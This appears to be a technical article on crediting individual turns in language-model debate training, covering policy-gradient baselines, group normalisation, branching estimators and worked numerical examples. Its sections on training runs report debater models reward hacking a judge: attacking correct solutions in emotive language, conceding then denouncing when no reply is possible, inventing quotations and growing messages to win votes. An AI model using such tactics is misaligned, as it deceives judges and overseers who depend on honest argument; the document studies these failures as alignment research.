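# Credit assignment in multi-round language-model debate: per-comparison rewards, value functions and Monte Carlo returns

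## Debate training and the problem of crediting single turns

Debate is a method for training AI systems, today mostly language models, in which two models take turns arguing about a question and a judge, either a person or a weaker model, decides which one won. Training then makes the winner's messages more likely and the loser's less likely. The hope is that a judge who could not check a difficult answer alone can still follow an argument about it, because the opponent has an incentive to point out the weakest step.

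A debate has several turns, each a complete message by one player, but only one verdict, which comes after the last turn. The training algorithm adjusts the models turn by turn, so it needs a number for how much each message contributed to winning or losing the debate. Finding that number is called the credit assignment problem in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which systems learn from rewards.

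### The debate game

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes debate as a game with five steps. Both agents see a question. Each states an answer, and the two answers may be the same. The agents then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. The judge reads the exchange and picks a winner, under an instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." Finally, the game is zero-sum, and each agent tries to maximise its own probability of winning. The agents learn by self-play, against the same model or a copy that is also in training. Since the point is to train good answers, Irving and colleagues note that at test time it is enough to stop once the agents have answered.

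"AI safety via debate" gives the example of a question about where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska, and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time. Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks, and if Alice has no answer to that, Bob wins. His win depends on both of his turns. "Bali" would have lost without the reply about the passport service, and that reply would have been useless in support of a worse destination. A judge who had to decide after Alice's objection would probably have picked Alaska.

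Recent experiments often give the two debaters different roles, with a proposer offering a solution and a critic attacking it. (Here "critic" means the debater, not the reward-predicting network that reinforcement-learning papers call by the same name.) Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained one model in both roles on mathematics problems, with a weaker model as a fixed judge. The judge receives the question and the players' visible messages, but not their private reasoning, and votes eight times on each debate. The proposer's reward is its share of the votes, *r*, and the critic's is 1 − *r*, so a six-to-two split for the proposer gives rewards of 0.75 and 0.25.

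Rewards of *r* and 1 − *r* make the game constant-sum, but subtracting one half from each makes it zero-sum without changing how turns rank. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), a theoretical paper, has the same payoffs in expectation. The first player's expected payoff is the probability that the verifier accepts, and the second player's is one minus that probability. A single win-or-loss verdict and an average of eight votes therefore give the players the same objective, as long as each vote comes from the same judge in the same way, though the average is less noisy.

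The founding paper, "AI safety via debate", did not have to solve credit assignment. In its experiment, two agents argued over which handwritten digit an image showed and revealed the image to a judge model one pixel at a time. Each agent chose its pixels by tree search, simulating 10,000 continuations per move to see what each move led to. Simulating that many continuations for every message would take too much compute with language models, so they have to learn from far fewer finished debates and from whatever training signal the trainer can get from each verdict.

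### A debate from one player's side

Researchers usually make the problem precise by describing a debate as a sequential decision problem, which is a series of situations with a choice in each and a reward at the end. *SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses this framework for language models playing tic-tac-toe, a simplified poker and a negotiation game against themselves. The framework also applies to debate, although a debate has a judge where those games have rules. Each choice is a whole message, and every reward before the end is zero. Most language-model training instead treats each token (a word or piece of a word) as a separate choice.

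In a debate, the situation a player faces is the prefix, which consists of the question and all visible turns before the current one. For the critic in a three-turn debate, the prefix is the question and the proposed solution. After the critic writes its critique, a rebuttal and then a verdict follow, and the critic controls neither. In the critic's learning problem, the rebuttal is therefore part of the environment, like the dice in backgammon. The critique is likewise part of the environment for the proposer.

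In self-play the opponent changes with every update, and Liu and colleagues point out that this makes the environment non-stationary. Any estimate of how good an objection is applies to the current opponent and may be out of date a few hundred updates later.

The prefix also has to contain everything that affects the rest of the debate. If players can reread private notes from earlier turns, the prefix should include those notes. Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of credit assignment for language models, constructs a case in which an action always coincides with a hidden variable. In that case, no amount of data on the text, the action and the outcome can show even whether the action helped or hurt.

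### The policy gradient

A language model gives every message it might write some probability. Policy-gradient training samples debates from the current players, attaches a weight to each turn, and shifts the model's parameters so that turns with positive weights become more likely and turns with negative weights less likely, in proportion to the weight. For player *p* the average shift is

$$g_p = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t \in T_p} \Psi_t \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(u_t \mid h_t)\right]$$

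Here $T_p$ is the set of turns that player *p* takes, $u_t$ is the message at turn *t*, $h_t$ is the prefix before it, and $\pi_\theta(u_t \mid h_t)$ is the probability that the model with parameters $\theta$ gives that message. Moving the parameters in the direction $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$ makes the message more likely. The weight $\Psi_t$ applies to every token in the turn, because the log-probability of a message is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities.

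With suitable weights, $g_p$ is the gradient of the player's expected reward for winning, with the opponent held fixed. Holding the opponent fixed matters when one model plays both roles. The two rewards always add up to the same total, so the gradient of their sum is zero and the model would learn nothing from it. Liu and colleagues instead add two one-sided gradients, in which each player's reward is applied only to that player's own turns.

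In this notation, credit assignment is the choice of $\Psi_t$. *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (Schulman, Moritz and colleagues, 2015) lists six options for this weight, all of which give the same gradient on average if the quantities in them are exact. Four definitions are enough to state all six.

The return, $G_t$, is the total reward that a player receives from turn *t* to the end of the debate. If the verdict is the only reward, the return is the same at each of the player's turns, so two of the six weights (all the reward in the debate, and the reward after the turn) are identical. They differ if the player also receives interim rewards.

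The value $V_p(h)$ is the expected return from a prefix $h$ if the current players continue. With a win worth 1 and a loss worth 0, it is the player's probability of winning from there.

The advantage of a turn is the amount by which it beats the player's average turn from the same prefix:

$$A_p(h_t, u_t) = \mathbb{E}[G_t \mid h_t, u_t] - V_p(h_t)$$

When a debate has no interim rewards, the expected return after a turn is the value of the longer prefix that includes it. The advantage of a turn is therefore the player's chance of winning after it minus the chance before it. Knowing those two probabilities for every turn would solve the credit assignment problem.

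A baseline, $b(h_t)$, is a number that the trainer subtracts from the return to reduce noise, chosen without reference to the turn being credited. Subtracting it looks like tampering with the reward, but it changes nothing on average. From any prefix, the probabilities of all possible messages sum to one, hence

$$\sum_u \pi_\theta(u \mid h)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(u \mid h) = \nabla_\theta \sum_u \pi_\theta(u \mid h) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

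and a constant times zero is zero. Schulman and colleagues prove the general version, in which the baseline may depend on anything that came before the turn. The critic's average win rate over past debates qualifies. The judge's opinion after reading the critique does not, because it depends on the critique. The value of the prefix is the natural candidate: the return minus the value averages out to the advantage, and weighting by the exact advantage gives close to the lowest variance possible.

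### Bias, variance and truth

A trainer estimates $g_p$ from a finite batch of debates, and the estimate can have both bias and variance. Its bias is the difference between its average over endless batches and the true gradient. Its variance measures how widely the estimates from single batches scatter around that average. Doubling the number of independent debates halves the variance but doesn't change the bias. Schulman and colleagues call bias the more pernicious of the two because, even with unlimited data, a biased estimate can stop training from converging or lead it to a poor solution that is not even a local optimum.

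The return mixes the effect of one turn with the effects of all the turns around it, so estimates of a single turn's effect have higher variance in longer interactions. Debates are short by current standards. Zhang describes agents whose tasks take 10 to more than 100 turns, while the main experiments of Kenton and colleagues use two or three. But much of the noise in a debate comes from an opponent who is trying to undo whatever the last turn achieved.

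Bias and variance here describe an estimate of expected winning, and don't measure whether the winner was right. An unbiased gradient trains a critic to do whatever persuades this judge against this proposer, including writing long, indignant critiques if those work. Kenton and colleagues saw something similar in preliminary runs without word limits, where the critic's messages grew until it won on almost all prompts, and a more accurate gradient would presumably have led to the same result faster.

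Whether truthful debaters tend to win depends on the rules of the debate and on the judge. Irving and colleagues base their case for debate on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, but they acknowledge that whether this holds in any particular setting is an empirical question. They worry, among other things, that people may believe an opening falsehood that agrees with what they already think. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) studies its title question with a formal model of the game. The strongest guarantee comes from the design of the protocol. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, the player who argues for the correct answer can always secure the larger expected payoff, provided that a protocol of the required kind exists for the problem.

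Some trainers don't want every turn to be honest. In their post *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton explain that they keep only the proposer's first response after training. In their view, a critic that lies is still useful if the pressure improves that first response. This position seems defensible, but it means that the critique's honesty must be measured separately, and no choice of $\Psi_t$ will supply it.

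### Three sources of credit

Monte Carlo methods play the debate to its end and use the actual verdict rather than a prediction. The simplest method gives every turn the final verdict as its weight. Branching, which takes more compute, samples several alternative turns or continuations from one shared prefix and compares how they end. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) surveys the field and finds that nearly all language-model training relies on Monte Carlo credit. It gives the standard description of the raw return as unbiased but high in variance. There is a stronger case that branching isolates the effect of a single turn. Zhang shows that if two actions start from the same restored state, and everything after them follows the same rules, the difference between their returns is an unbiased estimate of the effect of choosing one action over the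 other.

A value function is a model trained to predict the value of a prefix. It is trained on unfinished debates and their eventual outcomes, and it predicts who will win. A trainer can use the prediction only as a baseline, in which case the real verdict stays in the estimate and a bad prediction adds noise at worst. Or the prediction can replace the rest of the debate, which is called bootstrapping. The credit for a critique is then the predicted chance of winning after it minus the predicted chance before it. This usually cuts the variance greatly, because the estimate no longer depends on luck in the later turns and the final vote. But Schulman and colleagues show that the estimate is unbiased only if the value function is exact, and a value function for arguments in plain English will not be exact.

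A per-comparison reward depends on the result of one comparison and goes to the turn or turns compared. A turn might be compared with another reply from the same prefix, for instance, or with the opponent's turn in that round. The reward involves no explicit prediction about the rest of the debate, but unless the comparison is between final verdicts, using it assumes that turns which win comparisons also win debates. "Per-comparison reward" is a descriptive label for several published schemes that compare different things. *PROVE* (2026), on preventing collusion between agents, scores each decision that an agent submits only against the same decision in other runs. In cooperative debate, where models revise their answers together, *Beyond Solo and Consistency* (2026) rewards each choice to keep or cut a communication link according to whether the agent's answer was correct before and after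 that choice. Kenton and colleagues also tried a single-player version in which the judge picked the better of two solutions, which received a reward of 1 while the other received 0. None of these schemes involves adversarial debate before a judge, so for that setting they are evidence by analogy.

The same caution applies to much of the literature. Only four of the 56 core methods in Zhang's survey are multi-agent, so most of what is known about these estimators comes from models working alone, without the complication of an opponent.

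### A small debate with known values

The true advantage of a turn in a real debate is unknown, so it is hard to see what an estimator gets wrong. The example below uses invented numbers and is small enough to work out by hand.

The proposer has already given a solution. The critic either objects or concedes, with probability 1/2 each. The proposer then either answers or evades, again with probability 1/2 each and regardless of what the critic did. The judge declares a win or a loss.

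| Critic's turn | Proposer's reply | Share of debates | Proposer wins | Critic wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| objects | answers | 1/4 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| objects | evades | 1/4 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| concedes | answers | 1/4 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| concedes | evades | 1/4 | 0.7 | 0.3 |

Working backwards from the end gives the values. After an objection, the proposer wins with probability ½ × 0.6 + ½ × 0.2 = 0.4. After a concession, it wins with probability ½ × 0.9 + ½ × 0.7 = 0.8. Before the critique, an objection and a concession are equally likely, so the proposer's value is ½ × 0.4 + ½ × 0.8 = 0.6.

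The critic's values are one minus these: 0.6 after objecting, 0.2 after conceding and 0.4 before it speaks. Objecting therefore has an advantage of 0.6 − 0.4 = +0.2, and conceding has an advantage of 0.2 − 0.4 = −0.2. The table does not show whether the solution is correct. If it is, objecting is still better for the critic by the same margin.

The advantages of the proposer's possible replies depend on the critic's previous turn. After an objection, answering has an advantage of +0.2 and evading −0.2. After a concession, the advantages are +0.1 and −0.1, because the choice of reply affects the outcome less. The proposer's chances also drop from 0.6 to 0.4 when the critic objects, but none of the proposer's turns should be penalized for a drop they didn't cause. If a trainer ignores this and uses 0.6 as the baseline for every reply, then after a concession answering gets an average weight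 of +0.3 and evading gets +0.1, so even the worse reply has a positive weight. The gradient is still correct on average, because 0.6 doesn't depend on the reply, but it is noisier than it needs to be.

Raw verdicts are even noisier. The critic wins 40% of these debates. It objects and wins in 30% of all debates, and concedes and wins in 10%, so a quarter of its wins reward a concession, the worse turn. It loses the other 60%, and a third of those losses follow an objection, the better turn.

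Suppose the critic objects with probability $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$, where the single parameter *x* starts at zero. Its chance of winning is then $0.6\,\sigma(x) + 0.2\,(1-\sigma(x)) = 0.2 + 0.4\,\sigma(x)$, so the true gradient at *x* = 0 is 0.4 × ¼ = 0.1. The policy-gradient formula gives the same value. At *x* = 0, $\nabla \log \pi$ is +½ for an objection and −½ for a concession, and weighting each by its probability and advantage gives ½ × 0.2 × ½ + ½ × (−0.2) × (−½) = 0.1.

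With the raw verdict as the weight, one debate gives an estimate of +½ if the critic objects and wins (probability 0.3), −½ if it concedes and wins (probability 0.1), and zero if it loses. The average is 0.15 − 0.05 = 0.1, which is the correct value. None of the three possible estimates equals 0.1, and two are far from it, but the estimator is unbiased, so the average over enough debates will approach 0.1. An estimator that always returned 0.05 would have no variance but a bias of −0.05, which more debates would not remove.

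## Crediting every turn with the final verdict

Crediting every turn with the final verdict needs no extra model and no messages beyond those in the debates. A training step for one question goes as follows.

1. The current players hold *K* complete debates on the question, for instance eight. Each starts from the bare question, so the solutions differ as well as the arguments about them.
2. The judge scores every debate, which gives the proposer a reward *r* and the critic 1 − *r*.
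3. The trainer puts the eight proposer rewards in one group and the eight critic rewards in another.
4. From each reward the trainer subtracts the mean of its group.
5. The difference becomes the weight $\Psi_t$ for every turn that the player took in that debate.

Suppose the critic wins three of the eight debates. Its mean reward is 0.375, so each of its turns gets a weight of +0.625 in the debates it won and −0.375 in those it lost. In each debate, the proposer's turns get the critic's weight with the sign reversed. If a debate includes a rebuttal, the proposer's solution and rebuttal get the same weight, even if one is much better than the other. Kenton and colleagues also give the rebuttal the same reward as the solution. When all eight debates end the same way, every weight is zero and the players learn nothing from that question.

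### Bad turns in won debates

This procedure regularly rewards bad turns, but it is unbiased. If every outcome occurs at its expected frequency in 100 rounds of the small debate, the critic wins 30 of the 50 rounds in which it objects and 10 of the 50 in which it concedes. Subtracting the critic's average reward of 0.4 as a baseline gives each win a weight of +0.6 and each loss a weight of −0.4.

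The ten concessions in won debates each get +0.6, which is the wrong sign. But the other 40 get −0.4 each, so the total for concessions is 6 − 16 = −10, an average of −0.2. The total for objections is 18 − 8 = +10, an average of +0.2. These averages equal the advantages worked out earlier, and computing them didn't require identifying which turn decided any particular debate. The rest of each debate is a random sample of what can follow a turn, so the average return over many debates estimates the turn's expected return.

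The argument fails if the trainer selects debates by their outcome, for example by keeping only those the critic won. It also assumes that the same message recurs, and real players almost never write the same critique twice. The ten lucky concessions and the 40 unlucky ones would all be worded differently. Their effects cancel out only to the extent that the model treats them as similar, so that lowering the probability of one concession lowers the probability of others. In a single training step, each message appears once, with one verdict, and the noise in that verdict matters a great deal.

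### Which mean to subtract

Grouping by role matters because pooled rewards of *r* and 1 − *r* always average one half, even when one role wins far more often. In the small debate, pooling would make little difference, since the players' own averages are 0.6 and 0.4. But suppose the critic wins 95% of debates, as roughly happened when Kenton and colleagues set no limit on the length of critiques. With a baseline of one half, nearly every critique gets a weight of +0.5, whether good or bad, and the average squared weight is 0.25. With the critic's own mean as the baseline, the average squared weight is 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475, less than a fifth as much.

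The group mean does break the rule for baselines in a small way. A baseline must not depend on the turn in question, yet the mean includes the reward of the very debate from which the trainer subtracts it. The effect is easy to calculate. For a turn $u_i$ in debate *i*, with group mean $\bar r$,

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(r_i - \bar r)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(u_i \mid h_i)\right] = \left(1 - \frac{1}{K}\right)\mathbb{E}\left[r_i\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(u_i \mid h_i)\right]$$

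The rewards of the other debates contribute nothing on average, because those debates are independent of this one, but the debate's own reward cancels a fraction 1/*K* of itself. With eight debates, the average gradient is therefore seven-eighths of its proper length, which in the small debate is 0.0875 instead of 0.1.

A leave-one-out mean removes this bias by averaging only the other *K* − 1 rewards. In the example with three wins, a winning critic is compared with the other seven debates, two of which were wins, so its weight is 1 − 2/7 ≈ 0.71 instead of 0.625. Every weight grows by the same factor, *K*/(*K* − 1), so if all groups are the same size, the choice is equivalent to a slight change in the learning rate. The choice matters more when groups shrink, for example because the trainer discards debates with malformed messages, and in a group of two the ordinary mean halves the gradient.

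Many trainers also divide the weights by the group's standard deviation, which introduces a more serious bias. GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) does this, and Yang and colleagues name it as one of the two algorithms that dominate language-model training. On a single question with win-or-loss verdicts, the division changes only the length of the average step. Across several questions, it gives more weight to those with lopsided odds. If a player wins with probability *p*, the standard deviation is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which is 0.5 for an even contest and 0.3 when *p* is 0.1. With large groups, the trainer in effect maximises the average of $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ over questions instead of the average of *p*.

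That can reverse the direction of training. Suppose a small change in the critic's style raises its chance of winning by 0.6 percentage points on a question it wins half the time, and lowers it by 0.5 points on a question it wins 10% of the time. The change helps overall, but after the division the gain counts as 0.006/0.5 = 0.012 and the loss as 0.005/0.3 ≈ 0.017, so training moves away from the change. Groups of eight weaken the effect, because groups on the lopsided question are more often unanimous and drop out, but training still moves in the wrong direction in this example.

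Dividing by the standard deviation can also exaggerate small differences in vote share. Suppose the proposer wins seven debates by eight votes to none and an eighth by seven to one. The single dissenting vote out of 64 gives the eighth debate a normalised weight of −2.65, the same weight it would get if the proposer had lost it by eight votes to none.

### How much of the noise comes from each turn

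The variance of the verdict splits neatly into one part per turn and one part for the judge. Write $\delta_t$ for the change in a player's value caused by turn *t*, that is, $V_p(h_{t+1}) - V_p(h_t)$. For a debate of *T* turns on a fixed question, $h_{T+1}$ is the complete transcript. The final reward *G* is then the value at the start, plus all the changes, plus whatever the judge's vote adds at the end:

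$$G = V_p(h_1) + \sum_{t=1}^{T}\delta_t + \left(G - V_p(h_{T+1})\right)$$

The value of a prefix is already the average over everything that might come next. The next change therefore averages zero from any prefix, whatever the earlier changes were. Successive changes are uncorrelated, the cross terms vanish, and the variances add up:

$$\operatorname{Var}(G) = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}\left[\delta_t^2\right] + \mathbb{E}\left[\operatorname{Var}(G \mid h_{T+1})\right]$$

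In the small debate, the verdict has a variance of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. The critique moves the proposer's chance of winning from 0.6 to either 0.4 or 0.8, which contributes 0.2² = 0.04. The rebuttal moves that chance up or down by 0.2 after an objection and by 0.1 after a concession, which contributes an average of (0.04 + 0.01)/2 = 0.025. The remaining 0.175 comes from the judge, whose vote is never certain. It is the average of the variances of a single vote in the four rows of the table, which are 0.24, 0.16, 0.09 and 0.21.

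So the critique accounts for only a sixth of the variance in the verdict, and the randomness of a single vote accounts for nearly three-quarters. A complete debate would also have a term for the solution, which this example holds fixed.

What counts as noise depends on which turn the trainer is crediting. For the proposer's reply, the critique's 0.04 is noise from an earlier turn. A baseline that depends on the prefix could remove it, but the role mean of 0.6 is the same for every prefix and leaves it in. For the critique, the rebuttal's 0.025 is noise from a later turn, which no baseline can remove. To reduce it, the trainer has to average over several continuations from a shared prefix or predict how they would turn out.

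The variance of a win-or-loss verdict can never exceed 0.25, however long the debate, so longer debates divide the same variance among more turns. If ten turns mattered equally, each could account for at most 0.025, and its typical effect on the chance of winning would be under 16 percentage points. The number of debates needed to measure an effect grows with the inverse square of its size, so measuring a 5-point effect takes about 16 times as many debates as measuring a 20-point effect.

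### What extra votes remove

Judge noise is the largest term in the example and the easiest to reduce. Kenton and colleagues collect eight judge votes per debate, and averaging them divides the judge's variance by eight if the votes are independent for a fixed transcript.

| Source of variance | One vote | Average of eight votes |
|---|---|---|
| Critique | 0.040 | 0.040 |
| Rebuttal | 0.025 | 0.025 |
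| Judge | 0.175 | 0.022 |
| Total | 0.240 | 0.087 |

The variance of the critic's gradient estimate falls even further. The true gradient is 0.1, and with a single vote and no baseline, the estimate from one debate has a variance of 0.09. Subtracting the critic's mean of 0.4 reduces the variance to 0.05, and also averaging eight votes reduces it to about 0.012. A standard error of 0.01 would take 900 debates with the raw verdict, 500 with the baseline, and about 120 with the baseline and eight votes. With the exact advantage as the weight, both possible critiques give an estimate of exactly 0.1, so one debate would be enough. After eight votes, more than half of the remaining variance comes from the rebuttal, and further votes reduce the total only slightly.

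Extra votes don't correct the judge's consistent errors. If a bluff convinces the judge nine times out of ten, averaging over several votes removes most of the occasional lucky verdicts against it.

Averaging is also different from taking a majority vote. Kenton and colleagues found that their critic learned to object to ambiguities in the wording of a problem, such as whether a number had to be real or could be complex. These objections sometimes won a few votes but rarely a majority, so averaging rewards them and a majority vote mostly would not. But a majority vote would also give no reward for an honest objection that won three votes out of eight.

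If the judge answers without reasoning first, the trainer can skip the sampling and read the judge's probabilities directly. *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* describes an early training scheme that did this. A version of Claude 2 argued for both answers to a two-choice reading question, and the judge could not see the passage. The reward was the difference between the judge's logits for the two answers (the raw scores that a model turns into probabilities), with opposite signs for the two sides. This removes voting noise but changes the objective. Moving the judge from 50% to 60% confidence adds 0.41 to the reward, while moving it from 98% to 99% adds 0.70, so a debater still gains from arguing a point that the judge has already accepted.

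That work did not test rebuttals or raise the problem of assigning credit between turns, because each debater wrote only an opening statement, without seeing the other's. In earlier attempts at Anthropic, models had failed to engage with their opponents, and the researchers hoped that single statements would keep many of the benefits of debate. Later checkpoints of the debater generally won more often. When the researchers trained the judge as well, its accuracy on held-out questions rose from 73.1% to 77.7% in 50 steps, while a judge that saw no arguments stayed at about 67%.

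### Running averages and turn numbers

A trainer who cannot afford several debates per question can keep a running average instead. Liu and colleagues maintain one baseline for each game *g* and role *p*. After each game the baseline moves a little towards the latest reward *R*:

$$b_{g,p} \leftarrow \alpha\, b_{g,p} + (1-\alpha)R$$

The weight for each of that player's turns is then *R* minus the new baseline, which already includes *R*, so the weight equals α times the difference between *R* and the old baseline. As with the group mean, this makes the gradient smaller without changing its direction.

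Without this baseline, the models stopped reasoning before they moved, and their responses shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost nothing. Liu and colleagues date the collapse to within 100 training steps in one place and after 200 in another. Average scores on general reasoning tests fell from 44% to 40%, whereas with the baseline they rose from 40% to 47%. In these games a win is worth +1 and a loss −1, so the average over both players is always zero, and a pooled baseline is the same as none. The experiment therefore directly tests the effect of giving each role its own baseline. Both versions have the same average gradient from any given starting point, up to the factor α, and Liu and colleagues attribute the collapse to variance. The result suggests that an unbiased gradient estimate is not enough for stable training, though debates may differ from games with fixed rules in how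 easily training goes wrong.

In debate, a running average would cover many questions of differing difficulty. If the proposer wins 90% of debates on half of the questions and 30% on the other half, its overall average is 0.6 and the variance of the verdict is again 0.24. Of that, 0.09 reflects only which question came up. Replacing the running average with a mean for each question removes this part.

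Liu and colleagues also choose not to divide a message's weight by its length. Doing so would penalize each token of a long losing message less than each token of a short one, which would encourage longer losing messages from critics that already tend to write too much.

Another refinement is to compare returns only with others at the same turn number. *MICA* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) does this for emotional-support conversations, where a model tries to help a simulated user over as many as 30 turns. A judge model scores every reply by how far it moves the user towards a state in which their needs are met. The return at a turn is the discounted sum of the scores from that turn onwards. Returns varied systematically with the turn number, so the trainer takes four conversations from the same starting point and normalises each return using the mean and standard deviation for its turn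 number.

On the benchmark closest to the training task, this method alone raised Qwen3-8B from 13.3 to 36.1 points, compared with 33.7 for GRPO, which gave every turn the conversation's total reward. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct started at 15.7 and reached 54.5 with this method and 28.2 with GRPO. Zhang and colleagues got the best results by mixing in each turn's immediate score, which brought Qwen3-8B to 41.5 and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to 58.2. The gains over GRPO can't be attributed to grouping by turn number alone, because the method also leaves out rewards from before the turn, which GRPO's total includes.

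When every debate has the same number of turns and a single verdict, normalising by turn number changes nothing, because the mean at every turn number equals the role mean. The two means differ when there are intermediate rewards, such as interim verdicts or penalties for long messages, or when some debates end early. If some end early, the means for the last turns may come from only one or two debates. Two debates at turn four may also be in very different positions, so the mean for a turn number only roughly approximates the value of the prefix.

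### A training run on competition mathematics

Wells and colleagues (2026) trained debaters with whole-debate credit, in an experiment that Kenton and colleagues discuss as concurrent work. The debaters were copies of Qwen3-30B-A3B Instruct, and the questions came from the two hardest levels of MATH, a set of competition problems. The judge was a much weaker model, Llama 3.1 8B, in one set of runs and the Qwen model that the debaters started from in another.

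In the shorter of the two debate protocols, the proposer offered a solution and the critic attacked it. The longer one added a rebuttal and a final response, so the critic spoke last in both. The team also trained two baselines. In the first, which they call consultancy and expected to do worst, the proposer presented its solution to the judge without a critic. In the second, which they expected to do best, they rewarded the proposer directly for matching the reference answer.

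Each training step used 512 debates, eight on each of 64 questions. For each question, the team subtracted the mean proposer reward from the eight proposer rewards and the mean critic reward from the eight critic rewards. Small preliminary comparisons suggested that separating the roles helped.

The proposer's accuracy on held-out questions rose in every run. With the weak judge, both debate protocols finished between consultancy and training on reference answers, as the team had predicted. With the Qwen judge, the four curves were hard to tell apart, probably because that judge distinguished correct from incorrect solutions almost perfectly from the start, so debate could add little.

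The judge's verdicts got worse at the same time. In the longer protocol with the weak judge, the share of correct verdicts fell sharply after about 50 steps, mainly because the judge rejected more and more correct solutions. The same trend was slower and milder with the Qwen judge. Transcripts show that the critic learned to attack every solution in harsh, emotive language, calling it incomplete or not a proof even when nothing was wrong. In the longer protocol, it also learned to agree with the solution in its first turn and then denounce it in its last, when the proposer could no longer reply.

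The proposer kept improving even though the judge rejected most of its correct work, probably because the role mean is subtracted from each reward. Suppose the judge accepts 20% of correct solutions and 5% of wrong ones, and half of the solutions are correct. The proposer's mean reward is 0.125, so correct solutions get an average weight of +0.075 and wrong ones −0.075. Subtracting the mean removes the effect of the low overall acceptance rate, so the learning signal depends on the gap between the two rates. But the signal is weak, making up about 5% of the variance in the verdict. In about a third of groups, the judge would reject all eight solutions and the proposer would learn nothing.

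Wells and colleagues attribute the critic's tactics to the rules of the game, under which the critic gains only from rejection and has the last word. Whole-debate credit might also have contributed to the conceding tactic. When a critic concedes, attacks and wins, the concession gets the same positive weight as the attack. The concession deserves that credit if it lulled the proposer into a weak rebuttal. But if the final attack would have won anyway, the concession's true advantage is zero, and the habit could have spread through chance correlations in a noisy signal. The run cannot distinguish these explanations, because nobody replayed the same debates with a different first critique.

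Kenton and colleagues saw the opposite trend when the critic had only one turn. Their critic conceded often early in training and rarely by the end, even when prompted to confirm correct solutions. When the critic has no later turn in which to attack, conceding only loses votes, as in the small debate.

The evidence for debate's advantage over consultancy is thin. The published curves come from a single random seed, and the team put more work into the debate prompts than the consultancy prompts. Kenton and colleagues add that the debaters had nearly mastered the problems before training. They think this led the team to weaken the models artificially by limiting them to 768 tokens of reasoning. The finding about spurious critiques is better supported, because Kenton and colleagues saw similar behaviour with different models and a harder dataset. Their critic also began using bold type and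 capital letters, and it invented quotations when the judge was weakened.

Neither group has settled whether the critic needs training. Wells and colleagues did not compare against a fixed critic, but they mention forthcoming work in which a fixed critic may do better than a trained one. In preliminary experiments by Kenton and colleagues, fixed critics did no better than having no critic.

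## Branching the debate at one turn

Branching produces debates that are identical up to one turn and differ from there on. The trainer samples several alternative messages for that turn from the current model, continues the debate from each one to a verdict and compares the results. Wells and colleagues lacked such debates when they tried to explain their critic's early concessions.

Debates are easy to replay because they consist of text. In the experiments by Kenton and colleagues, the proposer writes its rebuttal from only the question and the visible transcript, so copying them restores the debate up to that turn. An agent that edits files or runs programs is harder to rewind because the trainer also has to restore the state of its tools.

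### The estimator and its noise

Suppose the trainer samples *K* alternative messages $u_1, \dots, u_K$ from a prefix *h*, plays *M* continuations of each, and collects *J* votes on every finished debate. The estimated return of message *i* is the share of its votes that the player wins:

$$\hat Q_i = \frac{1}{MJ}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sum_{j=1}^{J} v_{imj}$$

where $v_{imj}$ is 1 for a vote in the player's favour and 0 otherwise. Subtracting the average of the other alternatives gives the leave-one-out advantage:

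$$\hat A_i = \hat Q_i - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k \neq i}\hat Q_k$$

The other messages are independent draws from the player's own distribution, so their mean return is an unbiased estimate of the prefix's value. The expected value of $\hat A_i$ therefore equals the advantage of message $u_i$, even with only two alternatives and no trained predictor. VinePPO, a method for training a single model to reason, uses the same kind of continuation.

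The variance has one part from the message itself and one from the baseline. Let $C_i$ be the variance that later turns cause after message *i*, and $D_i$ the average variance of a single vote on the debates that follow it. Let *B* be the variance in value among the messages the player might write from this prefix, and let bars denote averages over those messages. Then

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat A_i \mid h, u_i) = \frac{1}{M}\left(C_i + \frac{D_i}{J}\right) + \frac{1}{K-1}\left[B + \frac{1}{M}\left(\bar C + \frac{\bar D}{J}\right)\right]$$

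More votes shrink only the *D* terms. More continuations shrink both *C* and *D*, and more alternatives improve the baseline.

In the small debate, the critic wins 60% of the time after raising an objection, so its return from one continuation with one vote has a variance of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. The proposer's reply contributes 0.04 of this, because the critic's chance of winning is 40% if the proposer answers and 80% if it evades. The vote contributes the other 0.20.

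| Eight votes on the critic's objection | From the reply | From the votes | Total variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight continuations, one vote each | 0.04 / 8 = 0.005 | 0.20 / 8 = 0.025 | 0.030 |
| One continuation, eight votes | 0.040 | 0.20 / 8 = 0.025 | 0.065 |

Both plans use eight judge calls and remove the same amount of judge noise, but with a single continuation the judge votes on the same reply all eight times. If the proposer happened to evade in that reply, the objection looks strong however often the judge reads the transcript. Eight continuations sample eight replies, so one chance evasion counts for only an eighth of the estimate.

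A continuation takes more compute than a vote if the players write long hidden reasoning before each message. If one continuation takes as much compute as *c* votes, the variance for a fixed compute budget is lowest at about $\sqrt{5c}$ votes per continuation in this example, where 5 is the ratio of vote noise to reply noise. That is about two votes per continuation when *c* = 1 and about seven when *c* = 10. When the critic speaks last, only the verdict follows the critique, so the trainer can use extra compute only for more votes.

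The estimated advantage of a single turn is noisy even when computing it takes a fair amount of compute. With eight alternative critiques, one continuation of each and eight votes per debate, the estimate for an objection with a true advantage of 0.2 has a variance of about 0.077, or a standard deviation of 0.28. This noise is tolerable in training, which averages over many such estimates, but the score of any one critique is unreliable.

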